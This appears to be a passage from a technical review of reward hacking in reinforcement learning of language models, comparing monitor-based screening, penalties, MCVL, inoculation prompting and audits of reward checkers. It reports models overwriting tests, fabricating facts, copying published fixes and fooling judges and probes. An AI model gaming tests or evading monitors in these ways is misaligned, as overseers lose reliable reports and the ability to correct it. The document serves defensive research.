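The researchers tested each response with five monitors, running each combination three times. The first monitor could run the real tests, so it made no errors. The second and third used the first monitor's flags, with some flipped at random to reduce accuracy to 90% and 70%. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the fifth was Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge.

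With perfect flags, the penalty left about 0% cheating and screening left 0.9%. Both sets of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Across all five monitors, cheating exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. But at the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with the penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

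With only 15 runs of each kind, a split of four to one could easily be chance. The individual runs are more informative because they show how each response fails.

### Why screening failed with perfect flags

Cheating slowly increased even though perfect screening removed every cheat from training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the test with ten runs of 400 steps, and cheating became dominant in four.

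The cause was a habit of replacing the tests, which didn't count as cheating when the answer was right. Such answers kept their full reward, so training could strengthen the habit. A model with that habit cheats whenever its solution is wrong. The earlier experiment in which honest solutions taught a model to cheat had a similar weakness.

Screening can even create a link between overwriting tests and success. Suppose a model gives 20 answers to a problem, overwrites the tests in half of them, and solves the problem 20% of the time either way. The ten ordinary answers include two right ones, and the ten overwriting answers include two right ones and eight cheats. Screening removes the cheats, so every remaining overwriting answer is right. Those two answers each get an advantage of +1.41, while the ordinary ones average −0.28, so training favours overwriting even though it did nothing to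 help solve the problem.

A penalty equal to the reward keeps the eight cheats in the group as failures. Both kinds of answer then have an average advantage of 0, so training does not reinforce the habit on average. If the flags are perfect, this penalty gives nearly every answer the reward it would have earned from untampered tests.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general formula for how such habits spread:

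change in the average level of a trait = covariance of w and s

In a small simulated model trained with GRPO, traits that tended to accompany good answers became more common, even though the reward didn't depend on them. A monitor used for screening should therefore flag every attempt to replace the tests, even when the attempt fails or the solution is right.

### When screening removes too much

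Screening can also fail because the monitor flags too many honest answers. Suppose a batch of 256 answers contains 50 honest right answers, 20 cheats and 186 honest failures, and the monitor misses two of the cheats. If it wrongly flags 5% of the honest answers, about 48 of the honest right answers remain, and the missed cheats make up 4% of the answers that earn full reward. If it wrongly flags 90%, only five remain, and the same two cheats make up 29%.

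The second update also uses about 26 answers instead of 256. Sampling more answers would refill the batch, but cheats would still make up 29% of it.

This happened in *Steering RL Training*. In one run, the probe came to flag more than half of all answers, and most of the rest were cheats it had missed. In another, the judge flagged nearly every answer, and almost all of those it didn't flag were cheats. Each update then made cheating more common in the next batch. Developers who use screening should track the share of answers flagged and pause training if it rises, even if the monitor still catches most cheats.

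### How large a penalty has to be

The one penalty run that failed badly used the monitor with 90% accuracy. A cheat earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, or 0.8 on average. An honest failure usually earned 0.5, so training favoured cheating over failing. *Steering RL Training* suggests raising the penalty from 3 to 4, which would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1.

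The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let R be the reward for passing, P the penalty, and J the share of cheats flagged minus the share of honest answers flagged. If the monitor flags right and wrong honest answers equally often, cheating pays better than honest work on any problem that the model solves with a probability below

1 − P · J / R

With 90% accuracy, J is 0.8. If the penalty P equals the reward R, cheating still scores higher on average than an honest attempt on problems that the model solves less than 20% of the time. For honest attempts to score higher even on problems the model never solves, P must exceed R / J, which is 3.75 here.

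The follow-up experiments mostly fit this rule. In a test before training, their main judge caught 67% of cheats and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest answers, giving a J of about 0.64. With a penalty equal to the reward, cheating would still have a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on problems the model solved less than 36% of the time, and its initial solve rate was about 20%. In most runs with this penalty, the model learned to cheat.

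Larger penalties suppressed cheating better, but they also increased the effect of the monitor's mistakes. In the harshest setting, the penalty rose with the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward. In that setting, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers, such as code that simply returned its input. In a typical collapse, nearly all the flagged answers were honest. A useless answer that wasn't flagged earned more than a real attempt that failed and was flagged, so training favoured useless answers. Only 12 of the 670 runs in the paper collapsed.

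#### The inaccurate judge

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 85% to 95% of cheats in *Steering RL Training*, but its overall accuracy during training was about 50%. It probably flagged about half of the honest answers, which gives a J of roughly 0.4. By the rule above, the penalty was much too small, yet cheating stayed below 20% in all three penalty runs. The model learned to cheat in two of the three screening runs.

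One possible explanation is that the judge also flagged many attempts to replace the tests, so this never became a habit. The runs may also have been too short for cheating to emerge. Either way, models trained with this judge learned much less about coding than those trained with the probe or perfect flags. That could still be a good trade-off for a developer who considers cheating far worse than slow learning.

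Training against a monitor can also reduce what the monitor detects without reducing the bad behaviour. This is one reason Wong and colleagues recommend screening over penalties when the monitor is a probe.

Both studies used Qwen3-4B, so their results may look better than they would with other models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that, after fine-tuning on cheats, GPT-OSS models generalised cheating to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

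### Testing an experience before admitting it

A monitor judges an episode by what it contains. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, instead test how learning from an experience would change the agent. Their method, MCVL, suits agents that store single steps of experience and learn from them repeatedly. It works in three steps:

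1. Copy the agent twice, then train one copy with the new experience and the other without it.
2. Estimate the total reward each copy would earn, using what the original agent has learned so far about rewards.
3. Admit the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

The paper proves its guarantees by assuming that every score is within ε of the agent's true performance. Two scores can be wrong in opposite directions, so a comparison can be off by up to 2ε. The method therefore rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. These guarantees cover one decision at a time, so losses of up to 2ε from admitted experiences could still add up.

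Keeping ε small is the hard part. If the method predicts n steps ahead and knows exactly how the environment behaves, the error is at most

(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) · e + γⁿ · v

where γ is the discount on future rewards, e is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step, and v is the largest error in the estimated value of everything after step n. With γ = 0.99 and n = 100, an error of 0.1 per step can contribute 6.3 to the total.

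The agent also needs some initial data without cheating, or it can't tell cheating from progress. In one task, the method did no better than ordinary training when the researchers left this data out. The method will also admit a cheat that the agent has already learned to value.

The method prevented cheating in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks when given suitable initial data. It did about as well as training on the true reward, though training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. An agent that skipped the comparison and relied on a fixed reward model learned from the initial data did equally well in five of the seven tasks, but it failed where that model had errors.

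In Opryshko and colleagues' experiments, dropping a rejected experience worked better than penalising it. Their method trains two copies of the agent for each candidate experience and compares them. Penalised experiences stayed in storage and discouraged both copies from cheating, so the comparison no longer showed how much harm a new experience would do. A cruder filter that dropped every experience with a surprising reward lost useful data, and the agent never reached the best performance. They did not test language models, for which training two copies per candidate would take far more compute.

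### Keeping the episode and changing the prompt

With inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the bad episode but changes its training prompt to ask for the bad behaviour. The model then learns to cheat on request, and should cheat less once the developer removes the request. This doesn't require a monitor, but the developer has to know which behaviour to describe.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that inoculation prompting reduced bad behaviour in four fine-tuning settings without much loss of useful skills. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training reduced it more when used in training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview.

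Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. *Steering RL Training* tested one prompt saying that the model's only aim was to pass the tests and another asking it to exploit any loophole it saw. Without the prompt, some of the resulting models rarely cheated, while others cheated almost every time. Adding an exact description of the loophole to the first prompt was the most effective way to prevent this cheating, but it also reduced coding ability the most, perhaps because a model that cheats throughout training gets little practice at solving problems. *Countdown-Code* had a much better result with two Qwen models, which cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training prompt and almost never without it.

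The task matters as well as the model. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three models on bad examples, with and without a form of inoculation that also adds clean examples. The table shows how much bad behaviour remained when the prompt didn't ask for it, first without inoculation and then with it. The first and last rows are scores out of 100, and the others are percentages.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
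|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric | 78 → 17 | 81 → 18 | 44 → 31 |
| Writing code that fits only the tests | 96 → 5 | 99 → 5 | 87 → 6 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 30 → 18 | not tested | 15 → 15 |
| Harassment | 25 → 18 | 23 → 20 | 9 → 20 |

Inoculation nearly eliminated code that fitted only the tests, but it did not reduce OLMo's agreement with wrong answers, and OLMo's harassment score rose. The clean examples may account for some of the improvements.

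Users can also still bring out the behaviour by typing the training prompt. When they did, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in the tests that could measure this. Dubiński and colleagues found that even a harmless system prompt could bring misalignment back. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with a new token that users can't type, which reduced the rate to 8% or less. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

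### Choosing a response

Repairing the environment is usually better than filtering its output. In another experiment by Wong and colleagues, a model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for accuracy, detail and quality. Doubling the weight on detail led it to invent facts, and after training Wikipedia supported only 11% of its claims. The supported share rose to 32% with their best judge and easier subjects, but it was 49% with equal weights and no monitor. In the LeetCode environment, loading the real test function after the model's code would have closed the loophole.

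Even a poor monitor can help developers find problems to fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that found published fixes and copied them instead of repairing the software themselves. The developers prepared the environments to prevent this, searched for remaining weaknesses and kept auditing during training. They also relabelled some bad episodes by having the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, rewrite the relevant turn and continue properly. Adding these examples to an earlier stage of training improved the model's behaviour.

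When a repair isn't possible, training on easier problems may make cheating less likely. In the follow-up LeetCode experiments, every unmonitored run learned to cheat when the model initially solved 20% of the problems, but only 60% of runs did when it initially solved 49%. Another option that needs no monitor is to penalise changes in how the model predicts the text of the prompt, but not changes in its answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026), this kept cheating below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

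The table suggests a response for each combination of data supply and monitor errors, which the developer should measure again as the model learns.

| Cheats missed | Honest answers flagged | Supply of data | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Large | Screen if the monitor also flags failed and unnecessary attempts to cheat; otherwise penalise |
| Few | Few | Small | Penalise, with a penalty above R / J |
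| Few | Many | Large | Penalise, accept slower learning and watch for useless answers |
| Few | Many | Small | Relabel: recheck the flagged answers and restore the rewards of honest ones |
| Many | Few | Either | Repair the environment, using the flagged answers to find the loophole |
| Many | Many | Either | Repair the environment and keep the flags out of training; if that is impossible, try easier problems or inoculation prompting |

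## Testing whether a filter slows or distorts learning

A developer has to measure the filter's error rates because the right response to a flagged signal depends on them. Error rates alone don't show whether losing good signals only slowed learning or changed what the model learned, so the developer also has to train models and compare them. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, which may expose a fault worth fixing before any training.

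### Auditing accepted items

The cheapest check is to draw a random sample of accepted items and have reliable reviewers look for bad ones. If a share s of accepted items is bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible after a clean sample:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A team that finds no bad items among 3,000 accepted items can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of accepted items are bad. The bound rises to 0.16% if the team finds one bad item and to 0.35% if it finds five. If reviewers notice only 80% of bad items, dividing the bound by 0.8 corrects for those they miss.

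In a pool of 100 million accepted documents, 0.1% is 100,000, and 250 were enough in the poisoning experiments. To rule out 250 bad documents in a pool of that size, reviewers would have to sample about 1.2 million and find no bad ones. For rare, severe material, it is better to search for items that resemble known misses, as OpenAI did with its image filter.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which answers to the same problem are not. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured checker errors in 24,998 groups of eight answers and found a correlation of 0.53 within groups. With k answers per problem and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent answers that a group is worth is

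k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Eight answers to the same problem therefore provide about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. If a team reviews 3,000 answers to 375 problems, the bound is roughly 0.5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent answers would give. Taking one answer from each of 3,000 problems avoids the correlation. The correlation may partly reflect how hard each problem is, as Xin notes, but the audit loses information whatever the cause.

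In RLVR, analyzing the training logs can't replace these reviews, because the logs don't show the accepted errors. Reviewing even some of the accepted answers can help correct the problem as well as measure it. In experiments by Moya and colleagues, including one with a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

### Auditing rejected items

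A clean sample of accepted items says nothing about lost good signals. A filter that rejected everything except a few bland documents would pass that audit easily, so the team also has to sample what the filter rejected. Let A be the share of the pool that the filter accepts, b the share of accepted items that are bad, and g the share of rejected items that are good. Then

share of good signals lost = (1 − A) · g / ((1 − A) · g + A · (1 − b))

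share of bad signals admitted = A · b / (A · b + (1 − A) · (1 − g))

Suppose a filter accepts 93.3% of a pool, and reviewers find that 0.21% of the accepted items are bad and 73% of the rejected items are good. The filter then loses 5% of the good signals and admits 10% of the bad ones. The audit of rejected items can be much smaller than the audit of accepted items, because good items are common among the rejections. A sample of 400 rejected items would put the loss between about 4.7% and 5.3%.

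Some rejections can be identified as mistakes without human review. In an earlier audit, *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct mathematical answers in ways that couldn't change their value, so every rejection was a mistake. Four common checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures, and these should be easy to fix. Gupta and Joshi add that the audit also found a checker that wrongly accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

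#### Splitting the audit by topic, language and difficulty

An average over the whole pool can hide a group where the filter works badly, so the team should sample each important topic, language and level of difficulty separately. The bound for each group is then weaker because it rests on fewer reviews. If a team splits 3,000 reviews evenly over ten topics and finds no bad items, it can say only that less than about 1% of the accepted items in each topic are bad. Xin found that correlation estimates for a category became unstable with fewer than 100 problems.

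A problem's difficulty is usually measured by how often the model solves it. If the team takes that rate from the checker it is auditing, a problem whose right answers the checker rejects will look hard. The team should therefore use a trusted check to set the difficulty levels. It should also draw a larger sample from the hardest level, because filters often lose most of their good signals there.

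### Deleting the same amount at random

The next check is the comparison described for pretraining filters, of models trained on unfiltered data, on filtered data, and on data with the same amount removed at random. The difference between the random-removal and unfiltered models shows the effect of having less data, and the difference between the filtered and random-removal models shows the effect of which data the filter removed.

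The numbers in this example are invented. A filter removes 20,000 of 100,000 documents. The developer trains three models on the full set and three on the filtered set, then averages the results for each set.

| Training data | General accuracy | Medical accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% | 55.0% | 4.0% |
| 20,000 removed at random | 59.0% | 54.0% | 4.0% |
| 20,000 removed by the filter | 59.5% | 48.0% | 1.0% |
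| Effect of quantity | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Effect of what was removed | +0.5 | −6.0 | −3.0 |

The filter reduces harmful answers by 3 points, while random deletion doesn't reduce them at all. But the filter also lowers medical accuracy by 7 points, only 1 of which comes from having less data. More documents from the same source could recover that point, but probably not the other 6. This loss barely shows up in general accuracy.

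The developer also needs to know how much results vary by chance. If models trained in the same way differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of three models has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The 0.5-point gain in general accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the 6-point loss in medical accuracy is too large for that to be a likely explanation. Each run that deletes documents at random should delete a different set, so that the measured variation includes the effect of which documents were deleted.

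For a fair comparison, the random version should remove as many tokens as the filter does, rather than as many documents, because filters may remove mostly long documents. Both versions should also train for the same number of steps. *Deep Ignorance* kept the steps equal by repeating some of the surviving text, but repetition doesn't replace the variety of the lost text.

The last row of the table also combines the benefit of removing bad documents with the harm of losing particular good ones. To separate these effects, the developer can restore the rejected documents that reviewers judged good and train again. If medical accuracy recovers and harmful answers stay low, the filter's mistakes caused the drop in accuracy. If harmful answers also rise, the reviewers may have missed something harmful in those documents.

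A suitable control for a reward checker is a trusted checker with its verdicts flipped at random, at the error rates measured for the real checker. Deleting answers at random would be the wrong control, because a rejected answer stays in training with a low reward. If training goes much worse with the real checker than with the randomly flipped one, the pattern of the real checker's errors is causing the harm.

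#### What published comparisons found

Deleting examples at random can produce much of the gain credited to a filter. In *MM-DataLoop* (Peng, Ju and colleagues, 2026), filtering the training data for a small image-and-text model raised its average score on five benchmarks by 0.49 points, to 62.95. Three versions with the same number of examples removed at random averaged 62.74, so choosing which examples to remove added only 0.21 points. That difference may be chance, since the random versions had a standard deviation of 0.28.

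The result can also depend on the model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, removed 244 of 1,000 training examples, either at random or with a filter meant to catch data that causes misalignment. The filter did better than random deletion for Qwen3.5-4B and a Nemotron model, but worse for GPT-4.1. A developer who tests a filter on a small model should therefore repeat the test on the model the filter is meant for, or at least on a second model family.

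Testing several thresholds is useful too. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) filtered a general post-training dataset to make Llama 3.2 1B harder to manipulate with hostile prompts. It compared a language model judge with a method that traces unsafe behaviour to individual examples.

| Share of data removed | Attacks that succeeded: judge | Attacks that succeeded: tracing method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
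| 10% | 35.0% | not given |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Both filters eventually made the model less safe than using no filter. The paper suggests that the judge ran out of harmful examples after removing about 10% of the data and started to remove harmless-looking ones that supported safety. If so, filtering distorted what the model learned. Removing 40% of the data at random would test this explanation, because a similar loss of safety would mean that the model just needed more data.

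### Looking for uneven losses

A developer can often find the cause of a distortion without training anything, by comparing the filter's acceptance rates for different kinds of good signal. In August 2026, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou compared languages this way in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*. They had three models answer the same 80 mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, eight times each. They scored the answers with a checker that required an exact match and a trusted one that recognised equivalent answers. The table gives the share of right answers that the exact-match checker rejected.

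| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

The checker rejected 308 of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in Japanese, 307 of them because the model had put the answer in angle brackets, writing <18> instead of 18. If a developer used this checker for rejection sampling, Japanese would make up about 30% of the model's correct answers but only 14% of the accepted ones.

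The language with the highest error rate differed between models, so the fault lay in how each model's usual answer formats interacted with the checker's rules. On a standard set of test answers, which used the same formats in every language, the checker's error rate was about 71% in all three, so the test did not reveal the differences between languages. An audit therefore has to use answers from the model being trained.

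Accuracy figures wouldn't have revealed the fault either. Llama got only 46.9% of the Japanese answers right, but the checker rejected few of those, so Llama's weakness in Japanese was real. Qwen3-8B got 75.0% right, but the checker rejected most of those. Zhou and colleagues suggest investigating when a checker rejects more than 30% of right answers in one language and the gap between languages exceeds 20 percentage points. These thresholds are only a rough guide because they come from three models.

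Reweighting the surviving answers could restore the balance, but fixing the checker is simpler here. Comparing only the number would have recovered about 95% of the rejected Japanese answers. Further training with the exact-match checker didn't remove the fault. In a small test with 17 problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 64.7% to 73.5%, while the gap in checker errors between languages went from 42 to 50 percentage points.

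### Measuring again during training

An audit covers the answers a model gave when the team sampled them, but the model's mistakes may become harder to recognise as it improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification* with 15 models that solved problems and judged one another's solutions without an answer key. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

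The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger model's errors weren't confined to harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. If the judge accepted 95% of right solutions from both models, its Youden's J would fall from 0.63 on the weaker model to 0.12 on the stronger one, and a reward based on the judge would carry little information.

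These were different models rather than one model at different stages of training, so Gupta and Joshi treat drift as a hypothesis for checkers that have an answer key. The evidence from training runs concerns other kinds of reward. In one run that rewarded agreement with the model's own majority answer, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%, a trend that didn't appear with a strong judge.

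Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. A team that can act on the results should measure more often, using fresh answers each time, because a fixed checker gives the same verdicts on old ones. The team should look especially closely when the checker's acceptance rate rises but a trusted score doesn't.

### An audit that predicted the errors but not the harm

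Even when a filter admits many bad signals, they may not do much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a July 2026 study, examined this using the weak tests that come with MBPP, a common set of short Python problems. Its author registered the main analyses in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing the most striking result afterwards.

Before training, the author sampled 16 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and counted how many of those that passed the original tests (about three per problem) failed a much larger set (about 105). The author then trained the model on 250 problems with GRPO for 400 steps, rewarding it for passing either the original tests or the larger set, and repeated each version five times.

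The audit predicted where training would reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems it had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set, compared with 2.1% on the others. The stricter tests improved accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. The weak tests mainly distorted the measurement of progress, raising the training reward 8.37 points above what the stricter tests gave.

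The model apparently didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set stayed at about 15% throughout training, and untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. The wrong programs also varied. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for the rewards to reinforce. The share of rewarded programs that failed didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other models either, although the check was too weak to be conclusive for one of them.

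This is good evidence that admitted errors can do little harm compared with losing correct programs, if the model doesn't exploit those errors. In that case, removing them doesn't justify losing many correct programs. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, and the experiment couldn't reliably detect losses between 0.2 and 1.5 points. A larger model might find a trick that these models missed. Models found such tricks in the experiments with trigger words and editable tests.

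The study also shows how audits go wrong. Programs written during training revealed leaks in 74 problems that the first audit had marked as clean. The audit had typically examined only 14 passing programs for each, and a clean sample of 14 is consistent with an error rate of up to 19%. The larger test set had faults too. As the author reviewed the rewarded programs that failed it, the share judged truly wrong fell from 69% to 60% to 48%. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the disputed rewards and take far less work than rewriting the tests for all 250.

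### Keeping one detector out of training

A detector can't measure how well a filter worked if the filter used that same detector. Suppose 1,000 accepted answers include 100 cheats, and two detectors each catch 80% of cheats, with independent errors. The team drops every answer the first detector flags, which leaves 20 cheats. The first detector now finds none, because these are the 20 it missed. The second finds 16, and dividing by its 80% catch rate gives the correct count, 20. If the team had used both detectors as filters, four cheats would remain and neither detector would find them.

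Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the model can learn to cheat in ways the first detector misses. At least one trusted detector should therefore not influence which signals the model learns from or what rewards it receives. That detector's catch rate should also be checked against human reviews, since cheats may become harder for it to recognise.

The held-out detector should work differently from the one used in training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges produced answers that also fooled the separate judge meant to evaluate them. They also cite a finding that nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. For code, tests that the model can't see or edit are better than another language model. For open-ended answers, the team may need human reviewers.

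A team can also undermine a held-out detector without training on it, by repeatedly adjusting the filter until the detector's score improves. Peng and colleagues used the same five benchmarks to guide 34 rounds of changes to their data and to score the results, so their best score is probably somewhat inflated. Chen and colleagues found that removing flagged examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, usually made models choose fewer misaligned answers on multiple-choice questions. But their second kind of test, an automated audit using open-ended conversations with the models, showed little advantage over keeping all the data.
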